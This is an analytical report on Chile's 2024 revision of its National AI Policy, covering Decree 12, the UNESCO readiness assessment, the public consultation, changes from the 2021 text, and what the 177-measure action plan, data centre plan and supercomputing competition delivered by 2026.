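# Chile's 2024 Update of its National AI Policy

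## What is Chile's National AI Policy, and why was it revised so soon?

Chile's National AI Policy sets out the government's goals for artificial intelligence up to 2031 and the themes its ministries should work on to reach them. President Sebastián Piñera's government adopted the first version in 2021. President Gabriel Boric's government presented a revised version, which replaced the original, on 2 May 2024, less than three years later. The Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (MinCiencia) wrote both versions and coordinates the other ministries that carry out the policy. The policy has three axes: enabling factors such as talent, infrastructure and data; development and adoption; and governance and ethics. The ministry kept these axes in the revision and added most of the new content to the third.

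### What a policy can do in Chilean law

The policy is legally a supreme decree, which the president signs with a minister and which needs no vote in Congress. The update is Decree 12, published in the official gazette, the Diario Oficial, as *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025). It approves the updated policy text and repeals Decree 20, which Piñera had used to approve the 2021 policy.

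A government can use a policy like this to give its ministries a common direction, assign them tasks, ask for progress reports and direct scholarships or research funds to AI. It would need a statute passed by Congress to require private companies to test a system before selling it, or to create fines for those that refuse. The policy's wording partly reflects these limits: 18 of its 33 objectives open with a verb meaning "promote", "encourage" or "drive forward". Others are more concrete, such as the one to review and update labour law.

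The policy is mild even towards the state. In *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*, a report for members of parliament, Guerra (2026) classed most of Chile's AI rules for public bodies as soft law, meaning guidance without strict legal obligations. A typical example is the circular that the science ministry sent to 309 state bodies in December 2023. Among other things, it recommended that officials keep sensitive personal data out of generative AI tools that their institution had neither contracted nor developed. But Guerra also points out that general statutes on administrative procedure, access to public information and data protection bind public bodies whether or not they use AI.

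The policy sets out objectives, while a separate action plan lists the measures (177 in the 2024 plan), each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. Decree 12 approves only the policy and leaves the detail to an updated plan "que será elaborado en el futuro" (to be drawn up in the future), so a government can presumably rewrite the plan without changing the decree. Legislation would come through the AI bill, which Boric's government sent to Congress on 7 May 2024, five days after presenting the update. *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) contrasts Chile's decision to start with a policy with the approach of Peru, which passed a law and its regulations first and put off its national strategy.

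### Where the 2021 policy came from

Work on the first policy began in the first half of 2019, when the science ministry and two other ministries compared foreign governments' published AI strategies and counted more than 30 AI initiatives in design or in use across Chilean public services. After seeing the analysis, President Piñera ordered a policy and an action plan. That September the science ministry convened 12 experts to help with a base document. The same month, the Senate's committee on future challenges (Comisión Desafíos del Futuro) gave Piñera its own report on the urgency of a strategy, and two academics who had led the writing of that report joined the experts.

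Public participation followed in 2020. The government counted more than 8,000 participants, according to the preamble of Decree 20 in the Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021). Over 5,300 of them attended webinars, about 1,300 answered an open call for contributions, and 400 took part in regional discussion groups. When the ministry put a draft out for comment from December 2020 to January 2021, 209 people and organisations responded.

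Piñera signed the decree on 20 September 2021, and the gazette published it on 3 December, three months before he left office. Chile followed Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Colombia, which had recently presented their own strategies, as Radio Antillanca reported at the launch.

The 2021 policy left room for an early revision. Under one of its four principles, it promised a path "en constante revisión" (under constant review) and committed to aligning its actions with international agreements that Chile might sign later. It also mentioned a set of ethical principles that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was still preparing. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted those principles as the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, after Piñera had signed the decree but before the gazette printed it. The policy was therefore already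 behind the main international text on AI ethics when it was published.

### Why Boric's government reopened it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months into Boric's term, and generative AI quickly came into ordinary use. In Decree 12, the ministry says it revised the policy because AI had developed so fast over the previous two years, widening the opportunities, challenges and gaps, above all in governance and ethics. While giving this reason, the ministry also praises the 2021 policy as a document with a high level of consensus that had become a policy of state.

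MinCiencia later gave a harsher account of the situation it had found in 2022, in *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the handover report it left for its successors in March 2026. According to the report, public services had no common guidance for buying or using AI systems. The network of contacts in other ministries was small and informal, and monitoring of the 2021 action plan had barely started. Nobody had measured how ready the state was to use AI, although Chile did well in international rankings. New harms were also reaching public debate, including sexualised images of minors, faked videos and impersonation.

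An outgoing government has an interest in describing what it inherited as poor, and the claims about weak coordination are hard to check from outside. It is easier to accept the government's points that Chile had no AI statute and no body to supervise the technology's risks in 2022, and that the public drafting of the 2021 policy took place two years before ChatGPT existed.

### The revision, from 2023 to early 2024

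The ministry consulted an expert committee again in 2023, asking for comments on the existing text. MinCiencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the designed edition of the update, lists 11 members. Nine held university posts, and the other two were the director of the state research funding agency and a data scientist who sits on company boards. The experts listed in MinCiencia's 2021 action plan included Aisén Etcheverry, who later signed the update as Boric's science minister.

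The largest piece of preparatory work was UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM). UNESCO designed it to help governments put the Recommendation into practice, since its principles had to be general enough for 193 states to accept. The method examines a country's law and regulation, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure to find out which institutions and rules would have to change before the country could apply the Recommendation. It combines figures with qualitative judgement to identify weaknesses such as ministries buying software that nobody there can evaluate. A country can have such weaknesses even if it leads its region in a ranking, as Chile did in the 2023 Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which the National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), a Chilean research centre, produces with the UN's regional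 economic commission.

In Chile the assessment ran from June to September 2023, and UNESCO published the report in October. More than 300 people from government, universities, industry and civil society took part. In Decree 12 the ministry describes a call to interested parties in every region of the country. The handover report lists six in-person working groups, each for a large zone of the country, and one national session online. In the 2024 edition the ministry calls Chile the first country in the world to apply the method, but in the handover report it calls Chile only the first in Latin America.

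The group of people involved was fairly small. CENIA helped carry out the readiness assessment, its director sat on the expert committee, and its index supplied much of the evidence on Chile's strengths in the new policy's introduction. These inputs were not fully independent of one another, though some overlap is hard to avoid in a country with few specialists.

Also in October 2023, the Chilean government, UNESCO and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, invited ministers and other senior officials to a regional summit in Santiago on the ethics of AI. The meeting produced the Santiago Declaration. Latin American governments had played little part in writing the AI principles that now circulate worldwide, and the signatories wanted a forum in which the region could work out a common position. The summit influenced the update mainly by strengthening the case for making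 international cooperation a separate theme.

Meanwhile, the Senate's future challenges committee, which had pressed for a strategy in 2019, was running working groups called "Legislando sobre la Inteligencia Artificial" ("Legislating on Artificial Intelligence"). The committee and the science ministry brought in specialists and held discussions with industry, academia and civil society. The ministry drew on the results for both the policy and the AI bill.

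### The public consultation

By January 2024 the ministry had a draft, and it ran an online consultation from 15 January to 15 March. The form, Subsecretaría de Ciencia's *Consulta Ciudadana Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, covered only one of the policy's three axes, "Eje 3: Gobernanza y Ética" (governance and ethics). Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Public Consultation on National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2024*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists ethical use in the public sector, climate change, children, work, gender, intellectual property and cultural heritage among the themes. The ministry posted its draft alongside the form, and Semanario Local (2024), a weekly newspaper, urged readers to read it and respond.

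The consultation drew 640 participants, three times as many as the draft of the 2021 policy and a good turnout for MinCiencia. The ministry's *Consultas públicas ciudadanas realizadas por el Ministerio de Ciencia* lists five earlier consultations, held between 2020 and 2023, which drew between 68 and 1,550 participants. Only one drew more than 640, and none stayed open as long as the AI form, which was available for two months. Agreement with the proposals ranged from 78.3% to 91.7%, depending on the category.

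The percentages describe only the 640 people who responded, who had heard about the form and were interested enough in the subject to answer. Without a random sample, there is no margin of error and no sound way to infer the views of Chileans in general. People who work with AI or follow it closely were probably over-represented, and people with poor internet access had little chance to take part. Respondents were also reacting to a text the ministry had already written. Someone can agree with every proposal on ethics and still think the money should go to computing capacity, or that Chile needs a law more than a policy.

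This kind of consultation is much better at finding faults than at measuring public support. A teacher may notice that the drafters forgot a group of pupils, or a lawyer may find an unworkable definition, and one such comment can be more useful than several hundred approvals. The launch publicity, as carried by Semanario Local, instead emphasized the approvals, saying that citizens had validated most of the proposed advances. It is safer to conclude only that few of the people interested enough to reply objected to the draft's direction.

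It is harder to establish which comments changed the text. In a footnote to Decree 12, the ministry cites a closing report on the consultation by title only, without a link or date, and a public copy is difficult to find. After the first consultation, MinCiencia issued a results report in October 2021 that covered how the drafters used the comments and on what grounds they accepted them.

### Signature, launch and publication

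Boric and Etcheverry signed Decree 12 on 11 April 2024, less than four weeks after the consultation closed. The public launch followed on 2 May at La Moneda, the presidential palace. The decree did not appear in the gazette until 28 January 2025, 292 days after it was signed, compared with 74 days for Piñera's decree.

The decree gives no reason for the gap. The Comptroller General's review of whether a decree is lawful, called *toma de razón*, does not alone account for the difference, because both this decree and Piñera's end with an order for it.

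For almost nine months, the government promoted one policy while another was formally in force. The president's message to Congress on the AI bill, which Diario Constitucional (2024) reproduced, describes the National AI Policy as still in force and the revision as an update of its governance and ethics axis. Because of the delay, the gazette printed a promise to draw up an action plan that had already been public since the previous May.

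## What changed between the 2021 and 2024 texts?

The update is about half as long as the policy it replaced. The 2021 text fills 36 pages of the Diario Oficial, and the 2024 text, published there in January 2025, fills 18. Much of the difference comes from cutting the explanations after each action, in which the ministry described what it meant to do and often with whom. The 2024 text keeps many of the actions but gives each only a line or two. This makes the policy quicker to read, but it is often harder to tell what a ministry would have to do to carry out an action.

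The overall goal also changed. In 2021 the government wanted to put Chile at the global forefront of AI, with research and innovation that would build new capacities in business, universities and the state. In 2024 it aimed to promote the ethical and responsible development and use of AI, so that AI could help drive a new model of development and growth.

The 2024 text dropped most of the numerical targets. Five of the 28 objectives in 2021 set targets based on the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They covered the number of people with advanced degrees in AI, AI research, AI's effect on economic growth, and women's share of AI work in research and in industry. Only two of the 33 objectives in the 2024 text still have such a target, one for AI research and one for women in research.

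### From four principles to three

Both texts begin with cross-cutting principles meant to guide every action. The 2021 policy had four: people's wellbeing, human rights and security; sustainable development; inclusion; and a "globalised and evolving" AI in line with international agreements. The 2024 update has three: ethical and responsible use centred on people, sustainable development, and cooperation with other countries and across society.

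Inclusion is no longer a separate principle, although it gained a section in the third axis. The 2021 principle named indigenous peoples and sexual diversity. The 2024 text mentions neither and refers more generally to ethnic and racial communities. The earlier government had also promised to encourage separate AI strategies for regions or groups of regions, whereas the update only commits the state to considering each territory's needs and strengths.

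### Seven guidelines on a European pattern

The ministry added seven guidelines for AI systems under the first principle. They follow the seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, in the same order and under nearly the same headings. An expert group set up by the European Commission published that document in 2019.

| Chile's guideline (2024) | EU requirement (2019) | What the Chilean guideline covers |
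|---|---|---|
| People-centred AI | Human agency and oversight | Dignity, autonomy and adequate human control |
| Robustness and security | Technical robustness and safety | Limiting foreseen and unforeseen harm; resistance to tampering |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and data governance | Compliance with privacy law and with rules on data quality |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, how it reached a result and what its limits are |
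| Diversity, non-discrimination and equality | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Equal access; avoiding discriminatory effects and unlawful bias |
| Social and environmental wellbeing | Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainable development and use |
| Accountability and responsibility | Accountability | Professional responsibility for a system's impact |

The ministry does not credit the EU guidelines, and its bibliography contains no EU document. UNESCO's Recommendation covers much of the same ground, but the order and headings suggest that the EU guidelines were the source. A European source is a little awkward for the ministry, because the update also complains that the debate over AI principles has taken place mostly in the Global North. In 2021 the ministry promised that Chile would follow its own path, not necessarily that of northern countries.

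The guidelines are written in the future tense ("AI systems will be developed and used..."), which makes them sound like rules, but the sentence that introduces them commits the government only to promoting them. No body is responsible for applying them, and some have too little detail to apply. The one on social and environmental wellbeing, for example, is a single sentence stating that AI systems will be developed and used sustainably.

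### The third axis grows from six themes to ten

The 2024 update renamed the third axis from "Ethics, Legal and Regulatory Aspects, and Socioeconomic Impacts" to "Governance and Ethics". The number of objectives in that axis rose from 10 to 18, while the number fell from 11 to 9 in the first axis and from 7 to 6 in the second.

| Sub-axis in 2021 | Sub-axis in 2024 | Objectives, 2021 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|
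| Ethics | Regulation and institutions | 2 → 2 |
| Impacts on work | Impacts on work | 2 → 3 |
| Consumer relations | (dropped) | 1 → 0 |
| Creation, intellectual and industrial property | Creation and intellectual property | 1 → 1 |
| Cybersecurity and cyberdefence | Secure digital ecosystem | 1 → 2 |
| Gender | Gender equality | 3 → 2 |
| (none) | International coordination | 0 → 2 |
| (none) | Environment and climate crisis | 0 → 2 |
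| (none) | Inclusion and non-discrimination | 0 → 2 |
| (none) | Children and adolescents | 0 → 1 |
| (none) | Culture and cultural heritage | 0 → 1 |

The most important change of wording is in the first row. In 2021 the ministry aimed to build "certezas regulatorias" (regulatory certainty). It planned an agile institution that would set requirements, advise existing regulators and avoid over-regulating the sector. It also meant to explore regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. In 2024 the aim became a "marco regulatorio integral" (comprehensive regulatory framework), and the ministry argued that AI needs "novel and different" regulation. This wording fits the AI bill that followed within weeks. The 2024 text no longer includes the planned institution. The new heading contains the word "institutions", but none of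 the actions under it would create or design one.

The clearest loss in the 2024 update is consumer protection. The 2021 policy had an objective on online commerce that called for sellers to tell customers when they were using AI and how it had reached decisions affecting them, such as refusing a contract or making a personalised offer. The ministry also wanted to stop algorithms from setting prices or terms based on gender or religion. The update has no objective or action on consumers. Its new transparency guideline covers some of this, but without the detail on prices and contracts.

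Cybersecurity gained a second objective, on disinformation, digital violence and their effects on mental health. Its two actions are to fund research, with special attention to children, adolescents and women, and to teach responsible use. Neither places any duty on the platforms where false or abusive material spreads. The new objective on children goes somewhat further, since it includes work on recommendations and rules to prevent abuse and protect children's data and their physical and mental wellbeing.

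### How much of it is new

The 2024 policy has 33 objectives, of which 14 are new. Thirteen of the new objectives are in the third axis, and one is under talent, in the first. The table in the booklet that MinCiencia issued in May 2024 shows 34 objectives and marks 15 as "NUEVO" (new), because it lists the training of civil servants in the ethical use of AI under both talent and regulation. The body of the booklet and the decree list it only under talent.

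Even that figure overstates the change, because roughly five of the 14 "new" objectives rework ones from the 2021 text. Using AI against climate change, for example, was an objective in the second axis in 2021. The 2024 update moves it to the third and keeps both of its actions almost unchanged. The three objectives on work build on two from 2021 about anticipating job losses, retraining workers and studying labour law, although updating that law is now an objective in itself.

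The fifth reworked objective, on inclusion, is wider but weaker than the original. In 2021 the ministry planned to set requirements for checking AI systems for gender discrimination throughout their life cycle, in proportion to how critical each use was. The 2024 update replaces this with a plan to promote tools that check for bias of any kind.

Another four objectives began as actions within older ones: two on international cooperation, one on ethical tools for the state and one on training in ethical use. That leaves about five with no close equivalent in 2021, on renewable energy for AI infrastructure, under-represented groups in AI research, children, cultural heritage, and disinformation. Another reader might classify one or two of these differently. The objective on regulation is not marked as new, although its meaning changed more than that of most objectives that are.

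### Little change in infrastructure and data

Nothing under infrastructure or data is labeled "NUEVO" (new), so there is little evidence that the update stressed data infrastructure. The policy's single objective on data is worded identically in both decrees. The six actions under it are nearly the same, except that the ministry now wants to implement data protection rules, whereas it earlier wanted to update them.

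The infrastructure objectives fell from four to two. The update drops the most ambitious one, to make Chile a global hub for the southern hemisphere, and refers instead to moving towards a regional centre. The 2021 text called in general terms for more storage and processing capacity, while the update calls specifically for high-performance computing, the kind of large-scale processing needed to train AI models. The introduction explains that Chile has fast internet but lacks its own computing capacity for AI.

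Most of the new material on data centres is in the environment section. It acknowledges that they use a lot of energy and calls for ways to assess and prevent the damage AI infrastructure can do.

### Generative AI is in the background

The spread of generative AI was one of the main reasons for the revision, but the term appears in only three places in the decree. The ministry lists it among the causes of faster adoption, cites it as a reason for regulation and mentions its impact on art and culture. No objective or action names it, and the glossary has no entry for it. The 2024 text also drops the 2021 definitions of machine learning and deep learning, the techniques generative systems rely on.

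Some of the objectives apply to generative AI in practice, especially those on disinformation and intellectual property. On intellectual property, the ministry asks whether a machine can hold rights and whether works made by machines deserve protection. It does not address whether developers may train models on protected works without permission, which matters more to many artists. The objective is to balance innovation with creators' rights, but it does not specify where that balance should lie.

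The 2024 section on jobs is also less careful than the 2021 version. The 2021 text gave several estimates of how much work machines might take over and noted that they varied by study and method. In 2024 the ministry presented a World Economic Forum forecast as fact, writing that 42% of business tasks "will be" automated by 2027.

### The state as a user of AI

The update is most practical on the state's use of AI. Four actions in the second axis, all from the 2021 text, aim to modernise public services faster by using AI in innovation projects, training staff and giving them incentives, modernising how the state buys AI, and publicising successful cases. The 2024 additions deal with how officials should use the technology. The ministry wants guidelines and standards for ethical use in the public sector, continuous training for officials, and ethical and transparency requirements in public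 procurement.

The procurement action could have effects beyond the state, because a public body can refuse to buy a system if the supplier will not explain how it works. Whether it does depends on the details of the requirements, which the policy does not give.

The 2024 update weakened one 2021 commitment on public-sector AI and dropped another. The 2021 policy had a separate objective on "algorithmic transparency", which called for timely and clear information about the algorithms that state bodies use to make decisions and the data behind them. The update has a general action on standards for transparency, accountability and data protection. In 2021 the ministry also planned indicators of AI's productivity in the state and a regularly updated national census of the AI systems used there. The 2024 text contains neither, although the ministry complains in it that reliable data on AI adoption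 are scarce.

### What the readiness assessment found, and what reached the text

Many of the additions match gaps that UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) had identified. Chile did well on internet access, mobile and broadband connections, and the breadth of its 2021 policy. It did worse on data centres and computing power, and on research, where public spending was 0.34% of GDP in 2020, low by OECD standards. It ranked 75th in the Open Data Inventory, an international comparison of official statistics. The report also found large gender gaps in science and technology and a pressing need to update data protection and cybersecurity laws.

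They found that Chile had no rules on government purchases of AI or on disinformation, and no mechanism for people harmed by an AI system to get redress. They also found no specific policy on AI's environmental effects or on using AI to preserve cultural heritage or indigenous languages.

The update touches on most of these gaps. It has sub-axes on the environment and cultural heritage, an objective on disinformation and an action on procurement. It does not cover redress or indigenous languages, although the section on culture mentions oral traditions at risk of disappearing.

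UNESCO made 20 recommendations, grouped under regulation, institutions and capacity building. Those that called for training, guidelines or support fared best in the 2024 text:

- **Clearly present:** ethical requirements in public purchasing, guidelines for ethical use, more AI specialists, investment in infrastructure with attention to its environmental effects, job retraining, diversity in science and technology, and participation in international standards.
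- **Present in part:** data protection, better statistics on AI use, and training for local officials, whom the text does not single out from other public employees. Culture has its own section, but without the working group that UNESCO proposed.
- **Absent:** AI strategies for local governments, regulatory sandboxes, a study of public trust in AI, measures to increase AI patents, a new governance structure for the policy, and early checks on how well the government was carrying it out.

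The last two omissions are the most serious because they concern who would run the policy and how anyone would know whether it was working. A government could reasonably leave some of this to an action plan, but the 2024 decree does not even name anyone to govern the policy's execution, whereas the 2021 decree had named an interministerial committee.

UNESCO's key recommendations also included fully integrating the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI into the third axis. Its themes are largely present, but the decree refers to the Recommendation directly only once, in the section on international coordination, and does not set out its principles. The bibliography cites a UNESCO web page about the drafting process, consulted in October 2020, rather than the text that member states adopted a year later.

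The overlap does not show that the assessment caused the changes. The government was already revising the policy when UNESCO published its findings, and the ministry's own staff helped gather information for the assessment. Some recommendations probably repeated what ministries were planning anyway. The assessors noted, for example, that the government was already preparing a national strategy on the future of work.

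### Inconsistencies in the text

The table of objectives in MinCiencia's booklet does not always match the chapters. It still has "regulatory certainty" where the chapters have "comprehensive regulatory framework". It commits the government to carrying out the national strategy on the future of work, while the chapters mention only studying AI's effects on jobs and anticipating strategies. It also retains two OECD targets, for economic growth and for women in industry, that are missing from the chapters. The table most likely came from an earlier draft and was not updated. The decree omits it, so only the wording in the chapters has official force, but anyone who reads just the table will misunderstand the policy's position on regulation.

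The decree also contains minor errors. Its timeline says the first policy was published in 2022, although the introduction correctly gives 2021. A footnote to the target for AI research compares an OECD average of 2.74 with a Chilean value of 0.33, without giving a unit. These figures appear to be percentages of GDP spent on all research, so they would be a poor measure of AI research. The glossary defines "sandbox", a word that appears nowhere else in the text.

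The glossary also has an older definition of AI than the introduction. The introduction uses the OECD's revised definition, under which a system works out from its inputs how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions" and may pursue explicit or implicit objectives. The glossary repeats the 2021 wording, which requires objectives set by humans and leaves out "content". The revised definition easily covers chatbots and image generators, which fit the older one only if it is read loosely. The introduction states that its definition applies for the purposes of the policy, so it should prevail if the two conflict.

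## What did the action plan promise, and what was delivered?

The 2024 plan assigned 177 measures to 14 ministries. About 100 had a deadline of 2026, and the government said the ministries would complete these before President Boric left office. It also promised to check progress every six months. In its handover report of March 2026, the science ministry describes many AI projects but does not say how many of the 177 measures were complete. Most of the projects it describes in detail began before the plan or came out of other government programmes. The two supercomputing centres the ministry had chosen had not yet received their funding.

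### What the plan contained

Marca Chile's *Minister of Science presents new Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024), an English version of the launch announcement, gives examples of the measures and the ministries responsible for them.

| Measure | Ministry |
|---|---|
| Research funds for using AI to make energy consumption more efficient | Science |
| Encouraging employment with AI tools | Labour |
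| Policies and guidelines to protect children and adolescents | Social Development |
| AI policies for cybersecurity | Interior |
| Ethical standards for publishing health databases | Health |

The announcement gives no budget, indicator or individual deadline for any of these. In the handover report, MinCiencia quotes one more measure, 1.2.1, which is to roll out and strengthen connectivity infrastructure "que garantice un acceso de calidad" (that guarantees good-quality access) by 2026.

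Without an indicator, it is hard to tell whether a ministry has met a commitment like this. The Ministry of Social Development, for example, could publish a short leaflet on protecting children or detailed rules for every public service, and either might count as "policies and guidelines". The general deadline was also loose. Boric's term ended in March 2026, so a ministry that finished that November would have met the plan's deadline but broken the promise the government made at the launch.

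Decree 12 approved only the policy and left the plan for later, so the decree does not commit any ministry to a particular measure. The plan stayed the same size for at least a year. *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a set of slides from June of that year, still gives 177 initiatives and 14 ministries.

The 2021 plan was slightly longer, with 185 initiatives under 70 priority actions. Semanario Local reported that Piñera's government also put public investment at 26 billion pesos (about US$30 million at the time). *Plan de Acción, Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, by Arancibia, Ávila and colleagues, listed a responsible body, a status and a starting year for each initiative, but no end date or cost.

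Many of the 2021 initiatives were only suggestions, which the drafters labelled "recommendations" because the responsible public body had not confirmed them. Of the 35 initiatives on talent, 23 were recommendations, 10 were under way and 2 were complete. One recommendation was to change the general education law so that technology professionals could teach in schools that had no suitable teachers. Some of the work under way had little to do with the policy, or even with AI. Corfo, the state development agency, was running free e-commerce courses for small firms, and the Education Ministry's programme to teach coding dated from 2019.

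The 2024 plan was better in at least one respect, because the ministries had reportedly agreed to the measures due by 2026. But when a plan lists existing work, it is easy to give the plan too much credit later. In Decree 12, published in the Diario Oficial, the science ministry lists what Chile had done since the first policy, including focusing doctoral scholarships on AI. According to the 2021 plan, that scheme began as a pilot in 2020, before Piñera signed the policy.

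### No count of completed measures

By the time Boric left office, the government should have carried out three of its six-monthly checks. MinCiencia reports that contacts in 18 ministries and services sent it regular updates, and that it set up a website to publish the plan's progress. But its handover chapter on the policy gives no completion figure and does not define "completed". The text under the heading "Medidas emblemáticas implementadas" (flagship measures implemented) describes the plan's new priorities but names no measures.

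The definition of "delivered" would matter a great deal. In November 2025, for example, the science ministry joined the Labour Ministry's national commission on future employment, and the commission agreed to write a chapter on AI for its national strategy. Someone checking the plan could count this as a finished step towards coordination or as a strategy still in progress. No worker had yet received training as a result.

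The ministry is more specific about coordination. A council of ministers for AI met for the first time in 2025. The ministry attributes this to the updated policy's "governance architecture", although the decree names no body to run the policy. The ministry also describes its network of contacts as a permanent mechanism, but advises its successors to formalise the network and rely less on informal arrangements. It says reliance on such arrangements was one of the weaknesses it found in 2022.

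Independent audits of the plan are hard to find. Broader assessments are consistent with slow delivery but do not measure it. *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público*, a guide from the Inter-American Development Bank (BID), describes a wide gap across Latin America between governments' strategies and their ability to carry them out, which the 2025 ILIA called "mucho plan y poca acción" (a lot of planning and little action). Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, reported a similar warning from the next ILIA edition, that AI strategies were advancing faster than their funding. Chile led the region again but still lagged behind European and Asian countries in infrastructure.

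### Guidance for public bodies

The clearest finished product is Circular 711, the science ministry's AI guidance for public bodies, which covers transparency, explainability, personal data and non-discrimination. The ministry calls it the first official and uniform guidance for the Chilean state and counts it among the main advances of Boric's term. However, the circular cannot have resulted from the 2024 plan. The ministry's handover report dates it to 2024, but the ministry sent it in December 2023, and Decree 12 mentions a ministerial circular among the steps already taken.

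The Finance Ministry is responsible for most of the state data strategy, which has its own action plan. In that plan, *Estrategia de Datos de la Administración del Estado*, each action has a responsible ministry, a description, a status and a deadline by quarter, though no budget. The statuses seem to date from early 2025, because the only completed actions were due by the first quarter of that year. The strategy includes several actions on AI in government:

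| Action | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Circular on the ethical use of AI | End of 2024 | Done |
| Promotion of algorithmic transparency | End of 2025 | Started |
| Training officials in the ethical use of AI | End of 2025 | Not started |
| Guide to good practice in using data for AI | End of 2025 | Not started |
| Guide to AI pilot projects | Early 2026 | Not started |
| AI centre for developing uses and testing rules | End of 2028 | Not started |

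The entry for the circular gives no number, so it may refer to Circular 711 or to a second circular. Most of the other deadlines were still some way off, so "not started" does not mean that the ministry had failed. It is more worrying that nobody had begun work on metrics for judging the strategy's progress, which were due by mid-2025. The AI centre would include a regulatory sandbox, an idea that the science ministry had dropped from the 2024 policy.

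The strategy and the AI policy partly overlap, but there is little sign that one led to the other. Several of the strategy's actions refer instead to Chile's digital government strategy and its 2019 law on the digital transformation of the state.

Local governments also received some help. From 2024 to 2025, the science ministry worked with the government's regional development office and its innovation laboratory on Municipios a la VanguardIA, a programme that taught municipalities basic skills and the risks of using AI. UNESCO had recommended local AI strategies, which would have been more ambitious.

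### Algorithm transparency and public purchasing

GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, runs the main public record of the algorithms Chilean agencies use, the Repositorio de Algoritmos Públicos. The science ministry (MinCiencia) sponsors the repository and sits on its committees. The repository had 50 entries in 2021 and 101 in 2024. MinCiencia gives the latest figure as 117, which it dates to December 2024 in the text and to 2025 in a chart. Agencies use the systems in areas such as health, public security and economic services.

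The repository is useful but probably far from complete. At the launch of the 2024 update, the government said that more than 100 public services were already using AI. If so, the repository's 117 entries are little more than one per service, and some of them are automated systems that may not use AI. The ministry also mentions gaps in technical and financial information.

GobLab also made free tools for agencies. One is a standard form for describing how a system works, another tests whether a predictive model treats groups unequally, and a third helps officials assess possible harm before they use a system. The state pensions and benefits agency (Instituto de Previsión Social) used the project's tools to document and evaluate systems that manage social benefits. The Council for Transparency, which oversees access to public information, worked with GobLab to write recommendations on algorithmic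 transparency, which agencies are not required to follow.

The science ministry's support probably helped the repository gain access to agencies, and the project fits the plan's aims closely. But the repository was running before Boric took office, with earlier funding from the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation laboratory and the state research agency, so the plan at most supported an existing project. The handover report recommends making the repository and its tools a regular part of how the state designs, buys and audits AI systems, so this had not happened by 2026.

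ChileCompra, the state procurement agency, worked with GobLab on standard tender documents, with ethical and transparency criteria, for data science and AI projects. ChileCompra and the government's digital office also updated the standard terms for buying data centre services. These terms cover security, continuity of service and efficiency, and the comptroller general issued opinions that reinforced the duty to use them. The terms may make the state's computing more reliable, but they do not require a supplier to explain how an AI system reaches its decisions.

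### The National Data Center Plan

The government published the National Data Center Plan in December 2024. Private companies had already expanded data centre capacity from 35 megawatts in 2013 to 198 in 2023, mostly around Santiago and Valparaíso, and residents worried about the centres' use of water and energy. The government wanted to make permits more predictable and steer new projects towards regions with plentiful renewable energy.

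The plan has nine measures, and MinCiencia reports on each of them, which makes delivery much easier to follow than for the AI plan.

| Measure | Position at the handover |
|---|---|
| Digital map for choosing sites | Developed, with more than 80 variables; ready for extension to more regions |
| Guide to critical permits | Published in September 2025 |
| Criteria for environmental assessment | Prepared; publication planned for January 2026 |
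| Clean production agreement | Preliminary work with the industry association; no agreement |
| Standard terms for state contracts | Updated |
| Skills for the industry | First job profiles in preparation |
| AI Campus, a regional computing centre | Preliminary design; proposed site in Antofagasta |
| Computing capacity for AI research | Under study as part of the campus |
| Committee to follow the plan | Meeting since 2025 |

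The government had made the most progress on documents and committees. It had not built the campus, and the institutions involved had not yet signed an agreement to collaborate on it. A guide to permits may help companies that want to build, but it does not give Chilean researchers access to computers. The clean production agreement would matter most to residents, since it would set externally audited targets for water, energy and emissions. Completing it depended on money and coordination from the next government.

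The idea for the data centre plan came from a cabinet group for growth and employment, which the science ministry joined in December 2023. The ministry links it to measure 1.2.1 of the AI plan, but that measure is about connectivity, and data centres do not fit it well. The AI plan seems to have given the ministry a place to list this work, but not to have prompted it.

### Supercomputing

Corfo and the science ministry opened a competition in 2024 for supercomputing centres specialising in AI. Mediabanco reported that Corfo would pay up to 80% of each project's cost, to a maximum of US$7 million, over up to five years. The money comes from payments under the state's contract with SQM, which extracts lithium from the Atacama salt flat. Each centre would have to reserve at least 10% of its capacity for public bodies.

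Corfo and the ministry chose two projects in April 2025. The University of Chile leads the first, with CENIA among its many partners, and plans a network of machines in several places for training and running AI models. Tecnoera, an internet services company, leads the second with two universities and would build its centre in Viña del Mar. The first is expected to serve more than 700 projects in its first year, and the second more than 500 companies.

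These are the winners' forecasts. MinCiencia says the projects had received no money and had not started work, though earlier in the same chapter it presents the competition as the start of a national supercomputing infrastructure. Even with full funding, Corfo would contribute at most US$14 million to the two centres combined.

The policy more plausibly influenced this project than most of the others. The 2024 text called for high-performance computing, and the competition opened the same year. The ministry says in the handover report that the policy does not explicitly mention supercomputing, but the glossary of its own booklet defines high-performance computing and refers to supercomputers. Still, Corfo might have opened the competition without an AI policy, because it was also part of a wider effort to turn income from natural resources into technology.

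### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is a project to build a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with data from Latin America and the Caribbean. CENIA proposed it in 2023, before the updated 2024 plan existed. The science ministry says it supported the proposal because it fitted the policy and the updated plan, so the policy may have helped the project win government backing.

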